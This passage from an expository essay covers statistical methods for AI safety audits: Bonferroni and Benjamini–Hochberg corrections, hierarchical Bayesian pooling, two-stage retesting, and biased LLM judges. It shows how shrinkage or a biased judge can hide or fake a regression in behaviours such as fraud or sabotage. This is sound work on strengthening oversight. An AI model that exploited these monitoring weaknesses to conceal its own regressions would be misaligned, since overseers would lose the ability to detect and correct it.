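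Their full family contains 46 tests for each combination of outcome and judge. For refusals under the main judge, the two Spanish differences are significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with adjusted p-values of 0.037. Gemini's Chinese difference narrowly misses significance, at 0.0515. None of the three is significant under Holm's procedure on the same 46 tests.

The Spanish results depend heavily on the other tests in the family. Their unadjusted p-values are 0.013, and their adjusted value of 0.037 among 46 tests means they ranked about 16th. If the higher-ranked tests had found no effects, the adjusted value would have been about 0.30. The family is padded with some very clear effects of translating the harmful part, which Zhou and colleagues calculated from the same responses. A family of only the four comparisons would have helped even more, because all three positive differences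 would have passed.

The positive-dependence condition is doubtful here too, because 24 of the 46 tests compare pairs of prompt versions and many of these pairs share a version. Benjamini and Yekutieli left open whether their result extends to such comparisons. Zhou and colleagues instead base their conclusion on Holm's procedure and report that the three differences are not significant under it. They also state that their corrections don't cover all outcomes and judges jointly.

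*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) studied whether language models have consistent preferences. The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. They tested whether a version's position helped predict how often a model chose it over other statements. They ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the 100 ladders separately for each of 16 model configurations.

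They explain that they expect at most 5% of the ladders they call significant for a model to be false discoveries on average. This is close to the actual guarantee if "on average" refers to repetitions of the whole experiment. The guarantee also requires a suitable form of dependence between the ladders, which may not be independent because the models compared all of them with the same 30 statements.

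The correction made little difference in this study because about 95% of the ladders passed. When 95 of 100 pass, the cutoff is 0.0475, close to the uncorrected 0.05. The cutoff still varied slightly between models. It was 0.0425 for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, where 85% of ladders passed, and 0.0495 for the base version of GLM-4.5, where 99% passed. A ladder with a p-value of 0.045 would therefore pass for GLM-4.5 but not for Opus 4.6.

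Gong and Wen treated all 60 of their tests of prompt edits as one family. They call the two results that remained significant after correction "confirmatory" and the rest exploratory. "Confirmatory" is too strong, because controlling the false discovery rate limits the average share of false positives among significant results and does not confirm individual findings. With only two such results, a single error would make half of them false. One of the two also changed direction in one of three checks that each left out a dataset.

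## Can a hierarchical Bayesian model replace a correction?

All the corrections so far change only how large an estimated difference must be before the auditor declares it significant. A hierarchical Bayesian model changes the forty estimates themselves. The auditor assumes that the +3.6 is partly real worsening and partly chance, uses the other 39 categories to estimate how much is due to each, and reports a smaller number.

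Some statisticians think a hierarchical Bayesian model makes a separate correction unnecessary. They are mostly right when the auditor only wants to know which categories to investigate. But relying on the model to claim that no category got much worse can be dangerous, because its smaller estimates can make a serious decline look minor.

### Building the model in steps

The first layer of the hierarchical model describes sampling error. In each category, the auditor observes the true difference between the two AI models plus a chance error. The standard error *s* is 1.0 point in the invented audit.

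The second layer describes the true differences, which scatter around a mean μ with variance τ², so τ is the typical distance between one category's true change and the average change. Statisticians call this layer a prior because it describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the category's own data. Analysts often have to choose a prior, but here the auditor can estimate most of it because forty categories show how widely the differences scatter.

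If the chance errors are independent of the true differences, the two variances add up:

variance of the observed differences = τ² + *s*²

The forty observed differences have a mean of zero, so μ = 0. Their variance is 2.0, and chance accounts for 1.0 of that, so τ² = 1.0.

With normal distributions in both layers, a category with observed difference *d* gets

estimate = μ + (*d* − μ) × τ²/(τ² + *s*²)

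standard deviation = *s*τ/√(τ² + *s*²)

The fraction τ²/(τ² + *s*²) is the share of the variance in the observed differences that is real rather than sampling noise. In the invented audit it is one half, so each category's estimate is half its observed difference, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.71 points.

| Observed difference | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability that the new model is worse |
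|---|---|---|---|
| +3.6 | +1.80 | 0.4 to 3.2 | 99.5% |
| −3.1 | −1.55 | −2.9 to −0.2 | 1.4% |
| +3.0 | +1.50 | 0.1 to 2.9 | 98.3% |
| −2.4 | −1.20 | −2.6 to 0.2 | 4.5% |
| −2.2 | −1.10 | −2.5 to 0.3 | 6.0% |
| +2.1 | +1.05 | −0.3 to 2.4 | 93.1% |
| −2.0 | −1.00 | −2.4 to 0.4 | 7.9% |

Three intervals exclude zero, for the same three categories that are significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Statisticians call the method partial pooling, because each estimate uses both the category's own data and the pattern across all the others. Shrinkage is the pull of the estimates toward the average.

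The halving reflects the average true change over a long run of such audits. Suppose someone collected every category that ever showed a difference of +3.6. A few would have a true change that large, but many more would have a true change of one or two points and an unlucky batch of transcripts, because smaller changes are more common. If τ is 1.0, the true changes in this collection average 1.8.

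The last column gives the probability that the new model is worse in each category, which no p-value provides. If both layers are right, that probability is 99.5% for the first category, and the auditor can use it directly when weighing the downsides of acting. Under the same condition, each 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference.

#### The threshold depends on τ

An interval excludes zero when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. With μ = 0, this means

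*d* × τ²/(τ² + *s*²) > 1.96 × *s*τ/√(τ² + *s*²)

and rearranging gives

*d* > 1.96 × *s* × √(1 + *s*²/τ²)

| τ (points) | Estimate for the +3.6 | Difference needed (points) | Intervals that exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.7 | 4.38 | 0 |
| 1.0 | +1.8 | 2.77 | 3 |
| 2.0 | +2.9 | 2.19 | 5 |
| Very large | +3.6 | 1.96 | 7 |

Bonferroni becomes stricter with every category the auditor adds. The formula for the pooled threshold does not include the number of categories, and that threshold becomes stricter only if the true differences are small. When τ is below about 0.76 points, the pooled threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's threshold of 3.23.

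These results depend heavily on τ, and forty categories give a 95% range for it of about 0.6 to 1.5 points. At the low end, a difference must be almost 3.9 points for its interval to exclude zero, so even the +3.6 falls short. At the high end, 2.35 points is enough, and the −2.4 qualifies as well. A fully Bayesian analysis averages over this range instead of fixing τ at 1.0. With a flat prior on τ, the probability that the +3.0 is not a worsening rises from 1.7% to about 2%, and the same three intervals still exclude zero.

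### The argument for dropping corrections

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue for using such estimates in place of corrections. They doubt that two treatments ever have exactly the same effect, so they see little point in guarding against false positives in the strict sense. They worry instead about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size.

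Partial pooling helps correct exaggerated effect sizes by pulling estimates toward the average across categories. Bonferroni only widens the intervals, so its interval for the +3.6 is still centered on 3.6, even though the auditor noticed this category because its result was extreme.

Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test, in eight high schools. The raw estimates ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28. The standard errors were between 9 and 18 points, so the data gave almost no evidence that the effect of coaching differed between schools. After partial pooling, the gain of 28 became 11 and the loss of 3 became a gain of 6.

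They then simulated 1,000 such studies in which the true effects had a standard deviation of only 5 points, and compared every pair of schools. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and pooled estimates did so in 5%. The significant differences were in the right direction 63% of the time with ordinary tests and 89% of the time with pooled estimates. Doubling the standard deviation of the true effects to 10 points raised these rates of correct direction to 86% and 96%.

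Partial pooling can also detect more differences than a correction does. For average mathematics scores in US states, where the true differences are large compared with the noise, the pooled estimates supported more confident comparisons than a false discovery rate correction. This follows from the threshold formula, because *s*²/τ² is then close to zero and almost no correction is needed.

### No limit on false positives

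The 5% in that simulation is not a guarantee. It depends on how the true effects happened to be spread.

If none of the forty categories in an audit has changed, the estimate of τ² is usually close to zero, which raises the threshold, and only about 1% of such audits produce a false positive. But suppose that ten categories have changed by 4 points each, five in each direction, and the other thirty have not changed. The true differences then have a variance of 4, so τ is 2.0 and the threshold is 2.19 points. Each unchanged category has a 2.8% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the thirty passes is 58%, compared with at most 5% under Holm's procedure.

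An auditor looking for transcripts to read may not mind that the list would contain an average of about 0.9 false changes alongside 9.7 real ones. A developer who wants to announce a single regression, and to be wrong in at most 5% of announcements, still needs a correction.

The average also matters, because pooling pulls estimates toward μ, not zero. Gelman and colleagues show the benefit using data from a program for premature infants at eight sites, with separate estimates by birth weight. For the lighter infants, none of the pooled intervals came close to zero, while four of the eight Bonferroni intervals included it.

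In an audit, this pull can make regressions easier or harder to detect. If the new model were 1 point worse on average, with τ still at 1.0, a category would need a difference of only 1.77 points to count as a regression, less than an ordinary uncorrected test requires. If the new model were 1 point better on average, the same category would need 3.77 points. The +3.6 would shrink to +1.3, with an interval of −0.1 to 2.7. Improving most behaviors would therefore make it harder for a developer to detect the one that got worse.

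### Are behavior categories exchangeable?

Partial pooling assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that the auditor, before seeing the results, has no reason to expect a larger change in one category than in another. The model can then treat all the true differences as random draws from one distribution.

The assumption suits an audit less well than it suits eight schools that offer the same coaching. For example, a developer who trained the new model specifically to flatter users less would expect sycophancy to change more than sabotage. Gelman and colleagues accept that outcomes from very different domains need a more elaborate model. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat test tasks as independent draws from one population, but they similarly note that deliberately picked tasks may require a different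 model. This caveat is relevant to audits because auditors also pick behavior categories deliberately.

Padding the audit with style traits distorts partial pooling, as it does the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. If the auditor adds 20 traits that each differ by 5 points, half in each direction, the estimate of τ across all 60 categories rises from 1.0 to 3.0, and the threshold for the original 40 falls from 2.77 to 2.07. Six of the seven differences then pass the threshold, including the +2.1.

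Gelman and colleagues reply that standard corrections also treat all comparisons alike. Plain Bonferroni does, but it still controls the error rate when the categories have nothing in common. A hierarchical model does not guarantee this, so the auditor needs to build known differences between categories into it. When Gelman and colleagues pooled eight cognitive tests, for example, they let the average effect depend on the child's age at the test and on whether the test measured verbal skill. An auditor could similarly let μ depend on whether a category measures harm or style and whether the developer had targeted it in training.

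### One large regression among 39 unchanged categories

The main safety danger is a model that gets much worse in one respect and behaves as before in almost every other. Suppose 39 categories have not changed, so their observed differences have a variance of about 1.0, and fraud shows a difference of +5.0. The fraud difference would remain significant under any correction for multiple comparisons.

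The fraud result raises the total variance to (39 + 25)/40, or 1.6, so τ² is 0.6 and the shrinkage fraction is 0.375. The pooled estimate for fraud is +1.9, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.1. If the true worsening is about 5 points, it lies about 2 points above the top of the interval.

If the observed change were +3.6 instead of +5.0, the pooled estimate would be +0.8, with an interval of −0.1 to 1.8 that includes zero, even though a Bonferroni correction would detect the regression. Adding unchanged categories makes the problem worse. If the category with the +5.0 change were among 399 unchanged ones, its estimate would be +0.3 and the auditor would have no reason to single it out.

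This happens because the second layer uses a normal distribution. When its variance is small, that distribution gives a true change of 5 points almost no probability, so the calculation attributes most of the observed difference to chance.

Shrinkage also makes the test for reassuring claims easier to pass. To show that a category did not get worse by 3 points or more, an auditor who uses only that category's data needs an observed difference below 1.36 points. With the pooled estimates in the invented audit, any observed difference below 3.67 points would pass. Even the category with an observed difference of 3.6 points would pass, because the pooled model gives only a 4.5% chance that it truly worsened by 3 points or more.

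That calculation is correct if true changes follow a normal distribution with τ = 1.0, because a 3-point worsening would be very rare. But the reassurance about this category comes mostly from data on the other 39 categories. Developers should therefore use unpooled estimates to support claims about a non-inferiority margin.

### Priors that allow for an outlier

The usual response is to replace the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, in which large changes are rare but not nearly impossible. A Cauchy distribution, for example, would shrink the +5.0 by only about half a point. If the distribution were narrow, it would still strongly shrink differences close to the average.

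A mixture prior makes the idea of an outlier explicit. Each category has either not changed at all or has changed by an amount drawn from a wide distribution. Suppose the auditor expects one category in forty to change, by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. Bayes' rule compares how likely the observed difference is under each possibility:

odds of a real change = (1/39) × (probability density of *d* if changed)/(probability density of *d* if unchanged)

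For the +5.0, the ratio of densities is about 24,000, so the probability of a real change is 99.8% and the estimate is +4.5, which is much more sensible than +1.9.

For smaller differences, the probability of a real change depends heavily on the prior. For the +3.6, the ratio is 108 and the probability is 73%, but it would be 92% if the auditor expected one category in ten to change. The auditor can try to estimate the share of changed categories from the data, but an audit with one outlier among forty categories contains little information about how common outliers are. Data from earlier model releases might help if the same audit covered them.

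### Berry and Berry's model for side effects

Berry and Berry (2004), in *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety*, proposed a hierarchical model for side effects, or adverse events, that combines a mixture prior with grouping. It has three levels:

1. **Type of adverse event.** Patients in the control group suffer event *j* at one rate and patients on the drug at another. The number of affected patients in each group follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.
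2. **Body system.** Related events, such as all skin disorders, belong to one system.
3. **All body systems together.** The systems resemble one another to some degree, which the data help to determine.

The model works with log odds, where a rate *p* has log odds of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If θ is the drug's effect on the log odds of an event in body system *b*, then

θ = 0 with probability π_*b*

θ ~ Normal(μ_*b*, σ_*b*²) otherwise

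Each body system has its own proportion of unaffected events π_*b*, average effect μ_*b* and spread σ_*b*, all drawn from distributions that the body systems share. An increase in one skin disorder therefore makes an effect on another skin disorder more plausible, and may also make an effect on the digestive system slightly more plausible. Berry and Berry say that raised rates for several events are stronger evidence against the drug when the events belong to one body system than when they are scattered.

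In an audit, the old model replaces the control group, transcripts replace patients, and groups of related harms replace body systems. A simplified version without the mixture shows the effect of grouping. Suppose half of the variance τ² = 1.0 in the invented audit lies between eight groups of five categories and half lies within them. If the category with a difference of +2.1 is in a group where the other four show zero, its estimate is +0.9 and its interval includes zero. If its group also contains the categories with differences of +3.6 and +3.0, and the remaining two show zero, its estimate rises to +1.4, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.7.

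The estimates for the other two categories in that group also move, to +0.7 each, although the auditor observed no difference in either. These estimates are a reasonable hint to look closer, but a poor basis for saying that the new model got worse in those categories.

#### How well does it work?

In *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, Carragher (2015) simulated drug trials with 45 types of adverse events in eight body systems. The drug raised the rates of nine of these types, seven in one body system and two in another. The table gives totals over 500 simulated trials with 450 patients per group. For the hierarchical models, Carragher flagged an event at a posterior probability of 95%.

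| Method | Real effects detected, of 4,500 | False alarms, of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4,374 | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 3,258 | 12 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4,022 | 114 |
| Double FDR | 4,317 | 72 |
| Hierarchical model without a point mass at zero | 4,492 | 582 |
| Berry and Berry's model | 4,303 | 9 |

Berry and Berry's model produced slightly fewer false alarms than Bonferroni and found a third more of the real effects. But when the hierarchical model had no point mass, and so could not treat an effect as exactly zero, it produced almost as many false alarms as uncorrected tests (705 versus 707, with 1,100 patients per group).

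This is a problem for the claim that partial pooling alone can replace a correction, because most of the protection against false alarms came from the point mass when some events were unaffected. The simulation does favor grouping, because the real effects were clustered in two body systems, and Carragher reports smaller gaps between the methods when the events were independent. Carragher also calls the 95% cutoff arbitrary, and a stricter one would have reduced the false alarms.

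In an audit, categories that share transcripts have correlated errors. A grouped model that assumes independent errors will count one bad batch of transcripts as several results supporting one another. If the errors within the group of +3.6, +3.0 and +2.1 have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated average change for that group should be +0.7 points, not the +1.1 that the simplified model gives. An auditor with the transcripts can measure the correlations and include them in the first layer of the model.

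### Models for rare behaviors

The normal version needs enough incidents for the standard errors to be reliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agent rankings, models each success or failure directly because normal approximations are especially misleading near 0% and 100%. Serious misconduct usually has a rate close to 0%, so the same problem applies to it.

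A logistic model, like Berry and Berry's, avoids the approximation by using the counts and putting the second layer on the log odds. The log-odds scale also makes exchangeability more plausible. Doubling the odds changes the log odds by the same amount at any starting rate, but it raises a rate of 5% by about 4.5 percentage points and a rate of 0.1% by only about 0.1 points.

Another option is the beta-binomial model, which gives each category its own rate and draws the rates from a beta distribution, a distribution for numbers between 0 and 1. To compare two AI models on rare incidents, the auditor can apply the beta-binomial model to the new AI model's share of the incidents in each category. If both AI models have the same number of transcripts, a share of 50% means no change in the incident rate.

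Suppose the categories together suggest that this share usually lies between 30% and 70%, which a Beta(10, 10) distribution describes well. If all six sabotage incidents came from the new model, the estimated share is

(10 + 6)/(20 + 6) = 62%

which means about 1.6 times as many incidents as the old model. The probability that the new model is worse is 88%. Six incidents could never have passed Bonferroni for forty categories, so the hierarchical model at least keeps sabotage on the list of things to check.

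A hierarchical model also gives an estimate for a category with no incidents, but that estimate comes entirely from the other categories. Hardy and colleagues warn that in their own setting, too, a hierarchical prior can produce estimates for comparisons that the data barely support.

If one AI model worked for longer than the other, incidents should not be divided by the number of transcripts. In *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, Xia, Ma and Carlin extended Berry and Berry's model to incidents per year of exposure, using a Poisson distribution for the counts. For AI agents, the equivalent would be incidents per hour of work.

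### Evidence from AI evaluations

Several recent studies fit hierarchical models to AI evaluations, but they pool across questions, benchmarks or laboratory tasks. None pools across the behavior categories of a safety audit, which are probably less alike.

#### Pooling across questions

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates how consistently a language model answers questions, using only a few attempts at each. The "many metrics" are different summaries of the same successes and failures, such as the chance that 60 attempts all succeed. The paper assumes that each question has its own success rate, drawn from a mixture of beta distributions.

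Five attempts per question were used to predict results for 60 attempts. On a science test with 3,600 questions, pooling cut the average error from 13.7 to 1.4 percentage points. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, it cut the error only from 12.9 to 4.8 points. The two sets differ in other ways, but a distribution is easier to learn from thousands of questions than from thirty, and an audit with forty behavior categories is much closer in size to the mathematics set. Once there were as many attempts as the summary required, direct estimates were more accurate than pooled ones on the mathematics problems.

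An audit could pool this way within one category, treating scenarios as the questions. This would improve the estimate of how often the model misbehaves over many attempts, but it would not correct for having forty categories.

#### Pooling across benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has published a framework for hierarchical Bayesian models in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper states that the framework needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because a single model estimates all the parameters at once.

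The paper's main comparison is between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The hierarchical model pools the benchmarks within each domain and the domains within each AI model. Ordinary t-tests favored GPT-4o on one coding benchmark and one reasoning benchmark, and the hierarchical model found the same two differences. This example doesn't test whether pooling can replace a correction, because both differences were large, each benchmark had at least 1,000 questions, and any reasonable correction would have kept them.

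Estimating all categories together reduces false positives only if the model shrinks the estimates, and the amount of shrinkage depends on the priors. The prior in HiBayES assumes a typical spread between domains of around 0.1 in log odds, or 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%. In another of its examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The thousands of questions in that example easily outweighed the prior, but a handful of incidents per category in an audit could not.

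Luettgau and colleagues also call two AI models equivalent when one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. Auditors should not use this rule. If the old model misbehaved in 5 of 100 transcripts, its interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If the new model misbehaved in 800 of 10,000, its interval runs from 7.5% to 8.5%. The second interval lies inside the first, so the models would count as equivalent, mainly because the auditor collected so little data on the old one.

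*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares a hierarchical model with the bootstrap. In an invented example, models A and B tie on two large tasks, but on a small task of 200 questions, B answers 115 correctly and A answers 100. The bootstrap interval for A's average accuracy minus B's is −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points. The hierarchical interval is −2.1 to −0.3, which excludes zero and correctly favors B.

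The prior largely produced this result. It counted as much as about 4,000 extra questions per task, with an expected accuracy of 50% for A and 52.5% for B. If the prior had been centered on 50% for both models, the interval would have been about −1.0 to +0.7, which includes zero. A developer who expects the new model to be safer could bias an audit in the same way, so both models should get the same prior.

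A hierarchical Bayesian model can replace a correction only for the comparisons that it pools. Longjohn and colleagues still applied Bonferroni to their hierarchical intervals for the three pairs of AI models they compared. They were right to, because their model pools the tasks for each AI model separately and never shrinks the AI models toward one another. With a weak prior and plenty of data, the hierarchical model gave nearly the same results as a bootstrap. On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, both methods gave a difference of 0.3 points between the two best AI models, with intervals of −0.3 to 0.9 for the hierarchical model and −0.1 to 0.8 for the bootstrap.

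Pooling benchmarks can still help with an overall ranking. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of using one, raises the reliability of a ranking of AI models from 0.44 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they want to find what the benchmarks have in common, while an auditor looking for a regression in fraud wants to know how fraud differs from the other categories.

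#### Pooling across different outcomes

A biology trial most resembles an audit because it pools five distinct tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience internet access, either alone or with language models. The tasks ranged from using a pipette to producing a virus.

Without pooling, people with and without language models did not differ significantly on any task. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Only 4 of 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without, so the ratio of completion rates was 0.79.

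The researchers then fitted a hierarchical model that pooled all five tasks. Its estimated ratio was 1.32 for the core sequence (interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a new task of the same kind (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Pooling turned a slight disadvantage into a moderate advantage, although both intervals are consistent with either. Models without pooling gave similar overall estimates but different ones for individual tasks.

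Borrowing information between the tasks is defensible because they belong to one workflow and nine completions provide very little evidence by themselves. An auditor should still be wary of the result for a single task, because it depends on a modeling choice. Hong and colleagues chose their model after the trial and describe the analysis as post hoc. In an audit, the developer should specify the hierarchical model in advance, just as it would specify the family of comparisons for a correction.

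*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explicitly uses a hierarchical model to adjust for multiplicity. It tests whether stopping an evaluation early changes the conclusions by comparing full runs of 2,000 trials with shortened ones in several settings, then pools the results. Pooling also resolves the settings that were inconclusive on their own. This is reasonable when every setting tests the same effect, as it does here. It would be hard to defend using data on warmth to resolve an inconclusive result on fraud.

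The US standards agency NIST found that mixed models, a class that includes the logistic models above, gave accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently when the model was well specified. They also rest on more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check. An auditor could simulate new results from the fitted model and see how often they include a difference as large as the most extreme one observed. If they almost never do, the normal layer is wrong for that category.

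Auditors can also borrow information without shrinking the differences. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) have a language model score many items and people label a few. Their method learns from the other tasks how the model's scores relate to human labels, then uses the labels from the task in question to remove the remaining bias. Averaging the bias across tasks would give wrong answers whenever the tasks differ. Their confidence interval for each task stays valid in large samples even if the tasks have little in common, and it can be much narrower when labels are scarce. An auditor could use this method to improve the judge's scores in all forty categories but would still have to correct for making forty comparisons.

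## How can an audit avoid missing a real regression?

Correcting for forty comparisons prevents false positives, but it also makes real regressions harder to detect. Suppose the new model in the invented audit is truly 2.5 points worse on fraud. Because of chance, the observed difference will usually fall between +0.5 and +4.5 points. An uncorrected test, which requires an observed difference of at least +1.96, detects the regression with probability 0.71. The Bonferroni correction raises that threshold to +3.23 and lowers the probability of detection to 0.23.

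| True worsening (points) | Detected without correction | Detected with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 52% | 11% |
| 2.5 | 71% | 23% |
| 3 | 85% | 41% |
| 4 | 98% | 78% |

*The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* gives a formula for the average chance of detecting a true effect when the effects follow a normal distribution. If the true changes in the audit have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of 6.6 categories will be significant without a correction and 0.9 with a Bonferroni correction.

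More transcripts can restore the lost power. For an 80% chance of detection, the true worsening has to exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors, so

transcripts per model = 950 × ((threshold + 0.84)/2.5)²

with the threshold in standard errors. This gives about 1,190 transcripts without a correction and 2,520 with Bonferroni, or 2.1 times as many. Further comparisons add little to the bill, since correcting for 200 would take 2.6 times as many transcripts as no correction.

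An auditor with several main hypotheses can plan each test at its corrected significance level and, if time and money allow, use the largest sample that any of them needs, as *Selecting a sample size for studies with repeated measures* suggests. That sample may be much larger than the typical one. A category with a misconduct rate of 20% instead of 5% has over three times the variance, so detecting the same 2.5-point worsening under Bonferroni would take about 8,500 transcripts.

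Geneticists face the same problem on a larger scale. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* concludes that the Bonferroni correction may miss few effects when a study has tens of thousands of participants, but becomes too conservative when cases are scarce, as with rare diseases. Most audits are closer to the rare-disease case, since they have a few thousand transcripts at best and far fewer that bear on any one kind of misconduct.

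### The price of a missed regression

Missing a real effect is more serious in a safety audit than in most sciences, where a later study can still find it. A model may be released with the missed regression, which is far worse than having to investigate a false alarm.

A missed regression also becomes part of the baseline for the next audit. Suppose three releases in a row each get 2.5 points worse on fraud, and the developer compares each one only with its predecessor, using fresh transcripts. With a Bonferroni correction, there is a 45% chance that all three audits miss the decline, leaving the model 7.5 points worse than before the three releases. Keeping one older model as a fixed reference solves this, because a 7.5-point difference is almost impossible to miss.

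### Screening first, then retesting

An auditor can avoid much of the trade-off between false alarms and missed regressions by testing in two stages. In the first, the auditor screens all forty categories with a lenient threshold. In the second, the auditor reruns both models on fresh scenarios in the flagged categories only, and corrects for multiple comparisons across just those categories.

How lenient the screen should be depends on how many false leads the auditor can afford to follow up.

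| Screen flags a category at | Chance of flagging a real 2.5-point worsening | False flags expected if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| +3.23 | 23% | 0.03 |
| +1.96 | 71% | 1 |
| +1.28 | 89% | 4 |
| +0.84 | 95% | 8 |

With a threshold of +1.96 standard errors, the invented audit flags three regressions, at +3.6, +3.0 and +2.1. Each retest then uses a significance level of 0.05/3, or 0.0167, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.39 standard errors.

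The retests should be larger than the screen, because the hierarchical model estimated that the true worsening behind the +3.6 was only about 1.8 points. A retest with another 950 transcripts per model would have a 28% chance of confirming a worsening that size. With 3,800 per model, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, the threshold falls to 1.20 points, and the chance of confirmation rises to 89%.

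Suppose the three retests give +1.7, +1.4 and +0.3 points. The auditor can declare the first two regressions real. The third result has a 95% interval of −0.7 to +1.3, so the auditor can also conclude that any worsening there is well below the 3-point margin.

#### Why the data must be fresh

Suppose the screen flags *f* categories, of which *f*₀ have not really changed. Once the screen is over, this list is fixed, and the fresh results are independent of how the auditor arrived at it. Each unchanged category therefore passes its retest with probability at most 0.05/*f*. By Boole's inequality,

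chance of any false positive ≤ *f*₀ × 0.05/*f* ≤ 0.05

This holds for every list the screen could have produced, so it also holds on average. The auditor may even choose the list by intuition.

The argument fails if the auditor retests the flagged categories on the original data, because they were flagged for their low p-values in that data. If the screen flags one category at the 5% level, it is certain to pass a retest at 0.05/1 on the same data. With forty unchanged and independent categories, an auditor who took this shortcut would declare at least one false regression in 57% of audits.

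Rerunning the same scenarios helps only partly. If the original list happened to contain several fraud scenarios that the new model handles unusually badly, the model will probably handle them badly again.

#### When two stages are worth it

Ignoring the first batch of data in the final test makes a real regression harder to detect. If the auditor can only generate general-purpose transcripts that serve all forty categories at once, it is better to double the whole audit and test all the data together. A Bonferroni-corrected test on 1,900 transcripts per model detects a 2.5-point worsening 62% of the time, compared with 38% for screening on 950 and retesting three categories on another 950.

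A two-stage audit is worthwhile when the auditor can target the second stage at specific categories. In the earlier example of a narrow category, only 80 of 4,100 sessions gave the model a chance to misbehave. Repeating the entire audit would add 80 useful sessions, while writing 1,000 new scenarios for that category could add 1,000. Expensive methods, such as human review, also become affordable when there are three categories to check instead of forty.

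### Giving severe categories a lower threshold

An auditor can also give severe categories more weight under Bonferroni, as in the weighted Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because the proof holds as long as the forty categories' shares of the error allowance add up to 5%. The auditor could divide 4% evenly among the ten most severe categories and 1% evenly among the other thirty. A worsening would then be significant at 2.88 points in a severe category and 3.59 in a minor one. The chance of detecting a 2.5-point worsening would be 35% in a severe category and 14% in a minor one, instead of 23% in both.

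Unequal thresholds are more useful in the screen, where the limit is follow-up work. If the auditor flags severe categories at +1.0 and minor ones at +1.96, the screen catches a 2.5-point worsening in a severe category 93% of the time. With no real changes, it produces 2.3 false flags on average, which is manageable. As with families, the auditor has to decide in advance which categories belong in each group.

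### Comparing the harm with the cost of delay

Significance thresholds are a rough substitute for the decision a developer actually faces, which is whether to spend time on a category before release. The developer should investigate if

probability of a serious regression × chance that follow-up catches and fixes it × harm if released > cost of investigating

A developer might count a worsening of 2 points or more as serious. The hierarchical model gives a 9% probability that the category at +2.1 has worsened that much. If releasing such a model would do $25 million of harm, and follow-up would catch and fix the problem 80% of the time, the expected benefit of investigating is 0.09 × 0.8 × $25 million, or $1.8 million. If investigating costs $1 million, mostly because it delays the release, the developer should investigate, even though +2.1 is nowhere near significant after a correction.

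With these costs, a 5% probability of a serious regression is enough, and any observed difference above about +1.7 reaches it. For a minor category such as condescension, where the harm might be $2.5 million, the developer would need a 50% probability, which takes an observed difference of +4.0.

The dollar figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. But the decision depends only on their ratio, and a developer that won't state a ratio is still using one implicitly. A more serious problem is that the developer pays for the delay while other people suffer most of the harm, so it has a reason to underestimate the harm. Publishing the assumed costs before the audit would at least let outsiders object. The hierarchical model's weakness with large isolated regressions also applies here.

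### Errors that a rerun will repeat

Retesting on fresh scenarios removes the chance error in the first sample but doesn't correct a biased judge. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 24 of the new model's 950 transcripts as fraud because it misreads their style, but makes no mistakes on the old model's transcripts. This creates a false regression of 2.5 points. A retest on 3,800 transcripts with the same judge would find the same 2.5 points, now five standard errors from zero, and would appear to confirm the regression.

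Checking how often the judge agrees with people would not reveal the problem. This judge is right on 98.7% of the transcripts. Its Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is 0.88, a value researchers usually label "almost perfect". Arawjo warns against using such labels to justify testing raw judge scores. In his simulations, for many numerical agreement measures, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

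Arawjo's correction, which uses human labels, works only if the judge's scores are at least somewhat informative. His rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worthwhile, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. His software requires at least 15 human labels, but an audit needs many more, because if 5% of transcripts contain misconduct, a random sample of 15 would include only about one case.

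In the fraud example, the easiest check is to read every transcript that the judge marked, for both models. There are only about 120, and reading them would expose all 24 mistakes. To find misconduct that the judge missed, people would also have to read a random sample of unmarked transcripts.

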